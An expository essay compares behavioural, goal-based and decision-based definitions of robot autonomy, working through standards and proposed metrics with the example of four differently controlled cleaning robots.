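# Defining robot autonomy by behaviour or by goals and decisions, and what an observer can establish

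## The basic terms, and one robot built in four ways

In robotics, autonomy is a machine's capacity to act by itself. Engineers use the word for vacuum cleaners, warehouse carts, cars and drones, and diplomats use it for weapons. Someone buying a household robot wants to know whether the machine does the housework by itself or a hired operator controls it from another city. A safety inspector wants to know what the machine will do if its radio link drops. A soldier who sees a small tracked vehicle coming up the road wants to know whether anyone is steering it. All three are asking whether the machine is acting by itself, and the answer depends on what "by itself" means.

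Definitions of autonomy fall into three broad kinds. Under a behavioural definition, a robot is autonomous if it does its task without a human intervening. Under a goal definition, the robot must also have goals, or select or change them. Under a decision definition, it must choose among courses of action by reasoning, planning or learning. Official bodies have not settled on one definition, and the law school of the University of Queensland observes that people in regulatory debates misunderstand each other when they hold different views of autonomy. Within robotics, Vernon and Vincze (2017) put the number of types of autonomy at more than twenty in *Cognition-Autonomy Framework*, a report for a European robotics programme.

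### The vocabulary

In its standard vocabulary for robotics, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that has powered parts and "a degree of autonomy" and that moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The draft of the next edition (ISO, 2025) keeps that wording.

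Under this wording, a machine that moves only when a distant person moves it is not strictly a robot, though most people would call it one. ISO lists the teleoperated manipulator as an example of a "robotic device" instead. The phrase about sensing also excludes a machine that replays a fixed sequence of wheel turns, even if nobody touches it, because its movements do not depend on what is around it.

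A sensor measures something, either in the surroundings (a camera, a distance sensor) or in the robot itself (a counter on a wheel). The controller, which machine learning researchers call the policy, is whatever turns those measurements into movements. ISO uses the term for hardware and software, but a person with a joystick does the same job, so it helps to count the person as a controller too when discussing autonomy.

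A goal is a state of affairs that a controller works to bring about, such as being at the dock with the battery charging. A goal is assigned if someone set it for the robot, and it is the robot's own if the robot selected or formed it. A decision is the selection of one course of action over other available ones. People disagree about how much has to happen inside a machine before a selection counts as a decision.

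In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. ISO's examples are bomb disposal, space station assembly, underwater inspection and surgery. In a mixed case, which the draft vocabulary calls the semi-autonomous mode, a person steers while the robot's program runs, and either can override the other. For instance, the program can brake to avoid a collision that the person has not noticed.

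"Automatic" is an older, related term that is hard to distinguish from "autonomous". Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes *automatic control* (1984) as control "without human intervention, in response to the occurrence of predetermined conditions". Its entry for *automatic operation* (2013) omits the conditions and mentions only that the control equipment performs all its functions without action by a human operator. Both definitions are very close to ISO's definition of autonomy, and a robot that backs away whenever its bumper touches something satisfies all three.

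Some roboticists therefore put the boundary at decisions. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat autonomy as the part of automation in which the machine makes decisions while it operates. They contrast this with a factory welding robot, which corrects its own movements by feedback, so nobody has written out each motor command. But engineers have arranged the factory to prevent surprises and planned how the robot should respond to the variations that remain. On this account, an autonomous robot works where its designers could not list every situation beforehand. According to *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering society SAE International, robotics researchers had long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but casual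 use broadened the word until it meant the same as "automated".

The original sense of autonomy is stricter than any of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the word to the Greek *auto-nomos*, meaning self-law or self-rule, which described self-governing city-states in ancient Greece. The word was widely applied to persons only from the European Enlightenment, above all by Kant, who held that the will of a rational being is a law to itself. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that robotics and artificial intelligence used the word without the concept it originally named. In biology, law and ethics, he wrote, an autonomous thing makes its own law, whereas the robots of his day at most regulated themselves. He thought robots would need to make their own laws to cope with the places where people live. Vernon and Vincze are closer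 to Smithers than to ISO here. They report that most people agree that autonomy is a matter of self-determination, and so of how far a system determines its own goals.

### Four controllers, one path

A disc-shaped cleaning robot can illustrate these differences. It has two powered wheels, a camera and a distance sensor at the front. Its charging dock stands against the far wall of the living room and gives off an infrared signal. One afternoon the robot crosses the room, goes round a chair and stops at the dock. Suppose an engineer builds four versions of this robot with the same shell, motors and sensors, changing only the controller.

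The driven robot sends its camera picture to a person in another building, who steers it with a joystick, and the electronics on board pass the commands to the wheels. The driver sets the goal and makes the choices, such as passing the chair on the left. Some household vacuum cleaners can be driven remotely too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller and found he could reach other people's machines. A security flaw, which DJI has since patched, let him look through the cameras of vacuums in 24 countries. The Romo's phone app already offered remote control, according to TweakTown's *Thousands of DJI vacuums hacked across 24 countries, remote access*, so the same household machine can have a human driver at one time and run on its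 own software at another.

The rule-based robot has only three rules. If the infrared signal is stronger on one side, the robot turns towards that side. If the distance sensor registers something closer than twenty centimetres, the robot steers left, and this rule overrides the first. If the charging contacts carry a current, the robot stops its motors. It has no map and no memory, and its program contains no entry for "chair" or "reach the dock". The engineer had reaching the dock in mind when she wrote the rules, but the robot gets there because following them happens to lead to the dock in a room like this one.

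The planning robot has a map of the room, divided into small squares, and a stored goal, the square in front of the dock. It estimates which square it is on, searches for routes from there to the goal, discards any that cross an occupied square, and sets off along the shortest one left. When the distance sensor detects the chair, the program marks the squares it covers as occupied and searches again. This is a simple example of what Gammelli and colleagues call the See-Think-Act cycle. The robot processes raw sensor signals, uses them to estimate where it is and what surrounds it, decides what to do, and turns the decision into motion, which changes what it senses next. In practice the cycle is several loops running at different speeds. In their example drone, the map may refresh about twice a second and the planner may produce a trajectory about ten times a second, while the flight controller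 often runs two hundred times a second.

The trained robot has a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that takes in the camera picture and the distance reading and puts out two wheel speeds. The engineer adjusted these numbers over many practice runs instead of writing rules about chairs, either by having the network copy recorded drives or by rewarding runs that ended at the dock. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift in the field towards such end-to-end systems, including vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Seeing, thinking and acting are less clearly separated in these systems, but Gammelli and colleagues hold that all three functions must still be there to some degree for the robot to work. That leaves open where in the network the functions are and what form they take.

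On the afternoon in question, all four robots trace the same path at the same speed. The engineer could have produced this match by tuning the rules to this room and training the network on recordings of the planner.

There is a compact way to put what the four have in common. Engineers write a controller as a function π from everything the sensors have registered so far, o₁ up to oₜ, to the wheel command at that moment, uₜ:

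uₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ)

One afternoon supplies one sequence of readings and one sequence of commands. The four functions agree on that sequence. They may disagree on all the others, such as the sequence with a second chair in it or the one where the dock stands in a different corner. (The driver fits the formula only loosely, since she can change her mind for reasons that no sensor on the robot picks up.)

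Vernon and Vincze use the degree of autonomy to mean the balance between human assistance and automatic operation, and its strength to mean how much unpredictability the robot can deal with. The driven robot is at the manual end of the scale of degree, and the other three are at the automatic end. The autonomy of those three may differ a great deal in strength, but an observer couldn't see that in a quiet room with one chair in it.

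The table below shows how the three kinds of definition classify the four robots. ISO's definition is behavioural, and Gammelli and colleagues' definition centres on decisions. Goal definitions have two rows because the results differ greatly depending on whether an assigned goal is enough for autonomy.

| Kind of definition | Driven | Rule-based | Planning | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: does the task without human intervention | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
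| Goal: an assigned goal is enough | No | No, unless the designer's purpose counts | Yes | Disputed |
| Goal: the robot must set its own goals | No | No | No | No |
| Decision: chooses by reasoning, planning or learning | No | No | Yes | Yes, if a learned response counts as a choice |

Vernon and Vincze treat self-determination as a matter of degree, so for them a "no" in the third row would mean something close to zero. Every robot gets a "no" in that row. In the other rows, the driven robot always gets a "no" and the planning robot always gets a "yes", while the answers for the rule-based and trained robots vary by row or depend on a condition.

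### Three sources of evidence

Anyone with the engineer's notes can fill in that table. Someone without them has to find out which robot is on the carpet, and there are three ways to try.

Watching the robot is the easiest method. An onlooker can record its path, speed, pauses, and perhaps a hesitation before the chair. But the example is set up so that a record of the afternoon's path and speed fits all four controllers equally well. The record doesn't even settle the behavioural row, because it doesn't show whether a person in another building intervened by radio. People have mistaken teleoperated robots for autonomous ones.

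In an intervention test, the tester changes something on purpose and sees whether the behaviour changes. Blocking the radio signal should make the driven robot stop or coast while the others carry on. If the tester covers the infrared light on the dock, the rule-based robot can no longer tell where the dock is, but the planning robot still heads for the square it has stored. If the tester moves the dock to another wall, behind a screen, the planning robot may drive to the old location and find nothing to charge from. If three chairs are arranged in a horseshoe, the rule-based robot may move back and forth inside it until the battery runs out. What the trained robot does in these cases depends on what its training runs contained.

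Such tests can mislead. A planner may run on a server in another country, in which case cutting the link stops its robot just as it stops the driver's robot. SAE International similarly warns that the phrase "autonomous vehicle" obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside parties for important functions. More tests can rule out more possibilities, but in SAE International's view, nobody can specify a complete set that would conclusively identify a system's level on its scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the system to do. It gives the example of a driver who has wrongly fallen asleep behind the wheel of a level 3 car. She is still, by design, the person who must take over when the system issues a request, whatever a passer-by might conclude from seeing her asleep.

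The remaining source is the inside of the machine and the records around it: the code, the stored map, the operator's logs and the network's numbers. These quickly show how three of the robots work. A log of joystick commands shows that a person is driving, the three rules are short enough to read in full, and the planner's memory holds the coordinates of the dock and the routes it rejected. An observer can also read all of the trained robot's numbers, but none of them has a label such as "dock" or "go left".

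A property is observable here if someone can establish it from outside, without the design, the code or the operator's records. How much about autonomy is observable depends on three disputed questions. Can people tell, by watching a robot, whether a human is controlling it? Can behaviour, including behaviour under test, show that a rational decision-maker produced it? A rational decision-maker is a system that picks the action it expects to serve its goals best, given what it takes to be true. And when the controller is a trained network, does examining its internals settle whether it has goals or makes decisions, or are the internals open to the same uncertainty as the behaviour?

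## Autonomy as acting without a human operator

Researchers who study robots and their users mostly use the behavioural definition. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 full papers from two conferences and two journals in the field, all with some form of the word "autonomy" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", and another 27 used it only when summarising earlier work or discussing human autonomy. The remaining 235 defined robot autonomy, 98 explicitly and 137 by implication. Most of them, 178 (about 76%), defined it as the robot working without an operator.

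Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy. The other senses of the word were much less common, even though a paper could count towards more than one. Forty-nine papers used it to mean shared control, 34 the robot's thinking or deciding, and only three its goals. These counts depend partly on judgement, because most of the definitions were implicit and a single annotator classified most of the papers. However, the lead is so large that it would take a great many misclassifications to change the ranking.

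### What counts as doing without a human

ISO's definition does not mention planning or reasoning. They appear elsewhere in ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), as examples of the know-how that engineers use to raise a robot's degree of autonomy. So they are means to autonomy, not part of what it is. A robot that could manage alone by following three rules would be as autonomous as one that used a planner to achieve the same result.

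In a note to the definition, ISO allows people to evaluate the degree of autonomy for a particular application by "the quality of decision-making and independence from human". Decisions may therefore count towards how autonomous a machine is, although they have no part in whether it is autonomous at all.

"Human intervention" also needs limits. ISO defines an operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation. Pressing the start button therefore can't count as intervention, or no robot would qualify as autonomous. ISO's 2025 draft adds changing parameters and programs to the operator's job. Suppose the owner of the rule-based cleaning robot changes its turning distance from twenty to thirty centimetres while it is halfway across the room. She is doing an operator's work, but the definition leaves it unclear whether she has intervened.

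*Advancing Autonomous Robot Development and Adoption Through Standards*, from the engineering society IEEE, defines autonomy more briefly as "the ability to perform tasks without help". It adds that greater autonomy requires adaptive mechanisms for overcoming disturbances such as debris or a broken part.

The US framework ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) rates independence from humans, mission complexity and environmental difficulty on separate axes. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) quotes Huang and colleagues, who described the framework in 2007, as holding that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity". A robot that needs no help in an empty corridor and one that needs no help in a collapsed building would score the same on independence but very differently on the other two axes.

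Researchers in human-robot interaction often start from a definition by Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014). As Kim and colleagues quote it, the robot senses its surroundings, plans on that basis and acts with the intent of reaching a goal, all "without external control". The goal may come from a person or from the robot. This definition is stricter than ISO's because it requires planning, which excludes the rule-based cleaning robot. Kim and colleagues still class it as operational, and they interpret its accompanying scale as a division of labour in which the robot does 0% of the work if the operator does 100%.

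The scale has a practical purpose. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz describe Beer, Fisk and Rogers's approach as a way of dividing up work, in which designers list the tasks, decide which parts the robot can and will do, and then give a person some way to influence the robot.

### Why leave the controller out

The main attraction of defining autonomy as acting without a human operator is that people can test for it. A safety inspector needs a task, a place to try it and a record of what people did while the robot was working, but she doesn't need a theory of decisions. Two inspectors who disagree about whether a robot reached its dock by itself can check the operator's log, whereas it is hard to say what record would settle whether a neural network's response was a choice.

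ISO's definition also still applies when the technology changes, because it covers rules, planners and trained networks alike. The committee left it unchanged in the 2025 draft. If the standard had named a particular kind of reasoning, it would need rewriting whenever engineers found another way to do the same task.

Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. According to Pittman, the ten-level scales go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who were writing about people and computers controlling undersea machines. A finer measure is how long the operator can neglect the robot, which Brooks and colleagues varied in a study that Kim and colleagues describe, with a longer time meaning more autonomy. Unlike a count of interventions, this measure accounts for the time someone spends standing by and watching.

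People also behave differently toward a robot depending on whether a human operates it. In an experiment by Torre and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues summarise, participants were less likely to swerve to avoid colliding with an autonomous robot than with a teleoperated one.

But human involvement is a poor measure of how much the robot is doing. Kim and colleagues object to the zero-sum assumption that 90% human involvement implies 10% robot involvement. In their counterexample, a swarm of drones, the operator may be busy throughout while the drones are busy too. A teleoperated robot does almost nothing by itself, but its operator is equally busy, so it would have the same place on the scale as the swarm. Goodrich and colleagues similarly object that Sheridan's levels specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the machine but take its capability for granted.

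Experiments can also seem to disagree because they use "autonomy" in different senses. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy led to more trust in the robot and another in which it led to less. They think both can be right, because the first seems to have varied human intervention and the second the robot's cognitive abilities. This is a reason to say which sense one means, but it doesn't count against the behavioural sense in particular.

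### Counting a supervisor's interventions

Meakin (2021) proposed the most direct way to put a number on human independence. Meakin's *Quantifying Turing* extends the Contextual Autonomous Capability model, which came out of the same US work as ALFUS, with three separate metrics. Pittman reports the one for behavioural independence. Let N be the number of changes in the state of the surroundings during a trial, and S the number of times a supervisor interacts with the system. Apart from a scaling factor, the measure is

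B = (N − S) / N

Suppose the cleaning robot works for an hour in a busy flat where doors close, a child drops toys and somebody moves a chair. There are forty such changes, and the owner steps in for six of them. Then B = (40 − 6)/40 = 0.85, so the robot handled 85% of the changes without her. If she had stepped in every time, B would be zero.

Meakin maps the result to the human independence axis of ALFUS. The tester has to know what changed and what the supervisor did, but nothing about the controller. In this respect, the measure fits the behavioural definition very well.

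One weakness of B is that it depends on how the tester counts changes. If one tester counts a spill of toys as a single change and another counts each toy, N may go from 40 to 80. With the same six interventions, B then rises from 0.85 to 0.925, although the robot's behaviour is the same. Two robots' scores are comparable only if the same person counted the changes for both or the testers followed the same rule. If nothing in the room changes, N is zero and B is undefined. Testers also need a rule for counting interactions. Otherwise, a driver who moves the joystick two hundred times while steering around one chair would push B far below zero.

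A worse problem is that the ratio leaves out whether the robot completes its task. If the rule-based robot gets stuck in the horseshoe of chairs and nobody comes to help, then S = 0 and B = 1, the best possible score. ISO's definition avoids this by requiring that the robot be able to perform the task. The ratio therefore has to come with a record of whether the task got done.

Supervisors also differ in how readily they step in, so the measure strictly describes a robot together with a supervisor. A nervous owner who lifts the robot away from every table leg lowers its score, even if it would have coped, while a relaxed one raises it by letting the robot bump into things. A tester who wants to measure the robot alone should give every supervisor the same instructions, for instance to step in only when the robot has been stuck for two minutes.

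B also excludes anything that people did before the trial, though an engineer may have spent a year adjusting the rules to this one flat. Meakin distinguishes executive autonomy, a system's independence while it carries out its mission, from developmental autonomy. Supervisor interactions during a trial are relevant to executive autonomy. Kim and colleagues likewise treat the degree to which people have not fixed the behaviour in advance as a separate form of autonomy, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure it. One could count the "if" statements in the code, but the program would still determine what the robot does in any given situation.

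### Predicting a system from its own past

*Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) calls a system autonomous if its own past states improve a prediction of its future, compared with a prediction from the past states of external variables alone. Seth meant this as a version of autonomy as self-determination. The measure does not refer to an operator or a task. It treats a human driver as one external variable among others, and it can be applied to recordings.

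The method adapts a test that the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969, which Vančo (2012) describes in *Quantification of causal interactions in complex systems*. To test whether y influences x, one predicts x first from its own past values and then from the past values of both. If the second prediction has clearly smaller errors, y "Granger-causes" x. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth reversed the test to measure how much x's own past improves the prediction when the model already includes y's past.

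Let x be something about the system, such as the robot's wheel speed, and y something outside it. Two regressions predict x from a fixed number of earlier moments:

outside only: xₜ = b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₘyₜ₋ₘ + eₜ

both: xₜ = a₁xₜ₋₁ + … + aₘxₜ₋ₘ + c₁yₜ₋₁ + … + cₘyₜ₋ₘ + e′ₜ

The computer picks the coefficients that make the errors e and e′ as small as possible. The measure, which Seth calls G-autonomy, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

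G = ln( var(e) / var(e′) )

If the system's own past adds nothing to the prediction, the two error variances are equal and G = ln 1 = 0. If including the past cuts the error variance to a quarter, G = ln 4, or about 1.4.

The driven cleaning robot's score depends heavily on the choice of y. If the tester has recorded the joystick commands and uses them as y, they predict the speed well on their own, because the wheels follow the joystick closely. Suppose the error variance of this prediction is 1.02, and adding the robot's own past speeds lowers it to 1.00. Then G = ln 1.02 ≈ 0.02, and the measure correctly gives the robot almost no autonomy.

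If the joystick is now left out of the record and y is the distance to the chair, y predicts speed badly, with an error variance of 9. But because the driver steers smoothly, the speed a moment ago is a good guide to the current speed, and adding it reduces the variance to 1. G is now ln 9, about 2.2, so the driver's smooth steering is measured as the robot's self-determination.

This is a case of a general difficulty with Granger's method, which Vančo discusses. An unrecorded influence can create an apparent causal link where there is none, or hide a real one in noise. A variant called partial Granger causality is meant to reduce this distortion by looking for correlations among the prediction errors. It can help when an unknown disturbance affects several recorded variables at once. It is less clear that it helps when a person uses a radio to control exactly the variable the tester wants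 to explain.

So the tester has to know every important outside influence beforehand and decide what counts as outside. The planning robot's wheels also follow a stream of commands, which are left out of y only because they come from a program on board rather than a joystick. *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008), which proposes a related measure, explicitly takes the distinction between system and environment as its starting point. Its first measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment, but a robot influences what it senses every time it turns, which makes its own influence hard to separate from the environment's.

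G can also mislead when the record is very complete. Suppose a tester placed the robot's whole history of sensor readings outside the boundary and used a model flexible enough to learn the controller function π. If the controller always responded to the same history in the same way, the robot's own past would add nothing to the prediction, and G would be about zero however sophisticated the controller was. An actual regression covers only the last few moments and fits straight lines, so some of what it counts as autonomy is memory with an outside cause that the regression failed to capture.

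### Whether a pendulum passes

A pendulum makes a good test, because nobody thinks it is an autonomous machine. Pull one ten degrees to the side, let go, and photograph it six times per full swing. Ignoring friction, the angles are 10, 5, −5, −10, −5, 5 and then 10 again. Each angle is the previous one minus the one before that:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − θₜ₋₂

Two past angles therefore predict the next one exactly, while nothing else in the room predicts it. The pendulum is autonomous by the 2007 criterion, and G is infinite if there is no friction or measurement error.

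There is a technical reply. Vančo lists two conditions for the method: the series must be random, and its mean and variance must stay the same over time. A perfect pendulum isn't random, so perhaps the measure simply doesn't apply to it. But a real pendulum loses a little of its swing each time and gets small irregular pushes from the air. A reasonable description is

θₜ = 0.95θₜ₋₁ − 0.90θₜ₋₂ + push

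This satisfies both conditions. Its long-run variance is about seven times the variance of the pushes. If the recorded outside variable is useless, such as the brightness of the room, the error variance of the first regression is about seven times that of the second. G is then ln 7, or about 1.9, which is not far below its value for the driven robot when the joystick is not recorded.

So the pendulum passes the test unless the tester has recorded the air movements for long enough. Seth tried the measure on a simulated world of predators and prey, and reports that evolutionary adaptation raised the agents' scores. That is some evidence that G is useful for comparing agents that already sense and act, but not that a high G makes something an agent. ISO's definition excludes the pendulum because a pendulum has no sensors and no intended task. Anyone who uses G to measure autonomy would first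 have to add similar requirements.

### Comparing a machine with a person

Pittman wanted a measure that someone encountering an unknown machine could use. Pittman argues that existing measures depend on knowing the system's goals and capabilities, which designers and testers know but a bystander doesn't. Meakin's ratio depends on this knowledge, as does Antsaklis's measure, which starts from goals. One intended use is defence, because countering an autonomous system requires recognising it.

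The proposal compares what the machine does with what a person would do. The observer needs a table of the actions a person would take in a given situation, such as a left turn at a junction. She records the machine's actions as a sequence and calculates its edit distance from the human sequence, the smallest number of single changes (inserting, deleting or replacing an action) that turns one into the other. A larger distance means more autonomy. A score below 2 corresponds to level 1, a score from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5, following SAE International's scale. Pittman treats the result as a minimum level, because observation cannot establish a maximum.

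At a junction, the human sequence might be brake, signal, turn left, accelerate. A self-driving car that has learned from recordings of good drivers does exactly the same, so its distance from the human sequence is 0 and it gets level 1.

A second car has no driving software. A person steers it over a slow radio link, and the delay makes her clumsy. The car brakes, turns left a little, signals late, turns again, brakes, turns a third time and accelerates. It takes seven actions, while the table lists four. Deleting the three extra actions restores the human sequence, so the distance is 3 and the remote-controlled car gets level 3.

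Treating the result as a minimum corrects only one of the two ratings. The self-driving car is indeed at least level 1, but this is unhelpful because the conversion table has no level 0, so even an ordinary car with a person at the wheel gets level 1. The other car's rating is still wrong, because that car is below level 3.

The algorithm keeps an observed action only if the human table contains it, so a manoeuvre that no human driver would attempt never enters the score, even though it ought to be the best sign of a machine. The algorithm then computes the distance only if the observed set of actions is equivalent to the human set. If "equivalent" means the same actions in the same order, the distance is always zero. The junction example works if both sequences need only contain the same kinds of action. Differences also add up over long journeys, and Pittman gives no rule for fitting a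 distance of 40 into a range that ends at 5.9.

Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and reports no trial of it. The paper gives an algorithm but explicitly does not recommend it as a way to implement the measure. Pittman also acknowledges that the method is vulnerable to misleading input and covers only actions with a recorded human equivalent. A more serious problem is that the method assumes machines move differently from people. That may be true of some machines, but engineers who train a controller on human recordings are trying to make the machine move like a person.

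### The measures on one afternoon

The four cleaning robots followed the same path at the same speed, so they are a hard case for any measure of autonomy. The table uses the figures from the joystick example, with the chair counted as the only change in the surroundings.

| Measure | What the tester must have | Driven robot | Other three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes handled alone | The changes and the supervisor's log | 0 | 1 |
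| Gain from the system's own past | All outside influences, including joystick commands | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| The same, without the joystick commands | The surroundings only | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Distance from human actions | A table of human actions | Same as the others | Same as the driven robot |

Only the rows that use the operator's records distinguish the driven robot from the others. Someone with those records can easily test the behavioural definition, but a bystander will find it much harder because the robot may have a hidden operator.

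None of the rows separates the rule-based, planning and trained robots from each other. A defender of the behavioural definition would not object, because all three did the task alone and the definition requires nothing more.

### Thermostats and landmines

The usual objection to this definition is that it is too broad. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating or cooling. A pressure-operated landmine registers a weight and explodes. Each performs its intended task based on what it senses, without human intervention, so both seem to meet ISO's definition of autonomy, although neither is a robot in ISO's sense.

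Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, respond by separating automation from autonomy, much as Gammelli and colleagues do. They class thermostats, lifts and cruise control as automation because engineers fixed the rules in advance. This fits the intuition that thermostats aren't autonomous, but the distinction depends on how a system was designed, and an observer who sees a robot go round a chair can't tell whether its designers had anticipated chairs.

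Goodrich and colleagues keep the thermostat in and explain why it seems odd there. They define a robot's behaviour potential as all the courses of events that its algorithm can produce, from any starting state, within a time limit. Its success potential is the part of these that reaches the goal. Dividing the size of the second by the size of the first gives what they call fulfilment:

fulfilment = |success potential| / |behaviour potential|

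Their example is a thermostat that controls an air conditioner and has twenty minutes to cool a room to a chosen temperature or below. The room may start anywhere from −30 to 30 degrees, which gives 61 possible starts if only whole degrees are counted. If the chosen temperature is 20 degrees, an air conditioner that removes a quarter of a degree per minute can cool the room by five degrees in the time. It succeeds from the 56 starts at or below 25 degrees, so fulfilment is 56/61, or about 0.92. An air conditioner twice as strong succeeds from all 61, so fulfilment is 1.

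Goodrich and colleagues conclude that such a thermostat is autonomous in that it needs no human input, but not in the sense of being capable of many interesting behaviours, because its behaviour potential is small. This seems right, and it explains the intuition without appealing to the thermostat's internal workings.

The answer also depends on the task. If the room must be at exactly 20 degrees, the same strong air conditioner, following the same rule, succeeds only in the eleven starts from 20 to 30 degrees, and fulfilment falls from 1 to 0.18. There is no heater, so a room that starts colder stays too cold, assuming the air outside doesn't warm it.

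It also depends on the setting. Goodrich and colleagues simulated a robot that had to cross a grid with a wall in the way. On a slippery floor, where it moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time, the robot kept returning towards a cell near the start, because its policy treated the risk of hitting the wall in the narrow passages as too high. When it moved as intended 90% of the time, fulfilment was high. The second run also allowed more time and gave distant rewards more weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slippery floor. Still, the robot's hardware and the method for computing its policy were the same in both runs.

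The same reasoning applies to the landmine. Suppose four soldiers and six farmers each step on a mine, and all ten mines explode. If the task is to explode under a person's weight, all ten mines succeeded without help. If the task is to stop soldiers and spare everyone else, only four succeeded. A mine is fully autonomous at the first task but performs poorly at the second, where it would need a person to tell it when not to explode. Calling it autonomous at the first task doesn't imply that anyone should trust it with the second.

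This reply works, but it means that "autonomous" is an incomplete description without a task and a setting, just as "taller" is incomplete without something to compare against. It also means that a machine can get full marks on a trivial task, as a stone would for staying where it is. To compare machines usefully, people have to report the range of tasks and settings along with the degree of independence, much as ALFUS does with its three axes. They can establish that range by testing, so the definition stays behavioural.

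Testing cannot establish what the task is. An observer who sees a mine explode under a farmer doesn't know whether the mine has succeeded or failed until someone tells her what it was for. The word "intended" in ISO's definition refers to a purpose that a designer or user has in mind, and nobody can calculate a fulfilment ratio without knowing that purpose.

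## Autonomy as having or choosing goals

The "intended task" in ISO's definition can be entirely in the designer's mind. Goal-based definitions make goals part of autonomy, but differ on how much the machine must do with them. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes weak autonomy, where a machine chooses its actions but someone else defines its goals, from strong autonomy, where it also sets its own goals and values. Yamada writes that many current systems can choose good ways to reach a given goal but cannot set the goal themselves.

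### Achieving assigned goals under uncertainty

The least demanding goal definition comes from control engineering, the field behind autopilots and cruise control. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), Antsaklis calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all the goals under all the uncertainties by itself. For cruise control, the goal is a steady speed, and the uncertainties include the slope of the road, gusts of wind, the age of the car and whether the engine is hot or cold.

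Uncertainty matters because an engineer who knew everything in advance could program each movement. A train between airport terminals runs on fixed rails, and little is unpredictable apart from the flow of passengers. A car crossing a city has to cope with pedestrians, bad weather and drivers who change lanes without warning, so it needs much more autonomy to reach its destination.

All this is still close to the behavioural definition. Antsaklis deliberately leaves out the means, such as sensors or clever decision-making, and even counts a bacterium that reaches a light, as long as no unexpected obstacle blocks its way. What changes is that goals become part of the measurement. If g is a measure of the goals and u a measure of the uncertainties under which the system achieves them, the level of autonomy is

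L = g × u

The first measure should reflect the number, importance and complexity of the goals, and the second the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties.

Suppose a tester compares the rule-based and planning versions of the cleaning robot. The only goal is to reach the dock, so g = 1 for both, and the tester tries four disturbances.

| Disturbance | Rule-based robot reaches the dock | Planning robot reaches the dock |
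|---|---|---|
| A chair stands in a new place | Yes | Yes |
| A cloth covers the dock's infrared light | No | Yes |
| Three chairs form a horseshoe | No | Yes |
| The dock is on another wall, in plain view | Yes | No |

If each disturbance counts once, the rule-based robot has L = 1 × 2 = 2 and the planning robot has L = 1 × 3 = 3. But frequency is also supposed to matter, so if the owner moves the dock three times as often as anything else happens, that disturbance should count three times. The rule-based robot's level is then 1 + 3 = 4, and the planning robot's is still 3. If the planning robot can also drive to the kitchen table under the same three disturbances, it has two goals, and its level rises to 2 × 3 = 6, which is again higher than the rule-based robot's.

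The ranking depends on the weights unless one robot handles everything the other does and more. Antsaklis acknowledges that comparisons get more complex when the goals also differ.

Testers who would rather measure how much help a system needs can use a second version, L = g / i, where i measures the necessary outside interventions and is assumed to be inversely proportional to u. Antsaklis applies both versions to SAE International's driving levels, with g fixed at 10. In the first version, u is 0.1 at level 0 and rises in equal steps from 2 to 10 over levels 1 to 5, so the six levels get 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. In the second, i falls in equal steps from 10 to 2 over levels 0 to 4 and is 0.1 at level 5, so level 4 gets only 5 while level 5 still gets 100. The order of the levels stays the same, but the distances between them depend on the tester's choice of scale.

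### Selecting among goals

A chess computer achieves a difficult goal against an unpredictable opponent, yet people more readily credit a dog, or even a crude robot, with a mind of its own. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, suspect that most people would find the computer less autonomous than a fish even if it had eyes, batteries and arms to move the pieces. Their explanation is that it lacks the right kind of goals. It has only one thing to do, so it can't choose what to do.

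Covrigaru and Lindsay adapt a definition of a goal from the computer scientist Allen Newell. A goal consists of the system's current state and a set of final states that doesn't contain the current one. For the planning robot, the current state is the square it occupies, and the only final state is the square in front of the dock. They then sort goals into five contrasting pairs and ask which contrasts matter for autonomy.

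| Contrast | What it depends on | What autonomy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in or acquired | Whether the goal existed when the system started | Either will do |
| Endogenous or exogenous | Whether the goal arose inside or outside the system | Either will do |
| Single or multiple | How many goals there are | Multiple |
| Subgoal or top-level | Whether the goal exists only for the sake of another | Top-level |
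| Achievable or homeostatic | Whether reaching the goal ends it | Some homeostatic goals |

They illustrate the last contrast with washing dishes. When a mother asks her son to do the dishes, he is finished once the sink is empty. But when a butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboards, her goal is homeostatic, and she is never finished because every meal gives her more to do.

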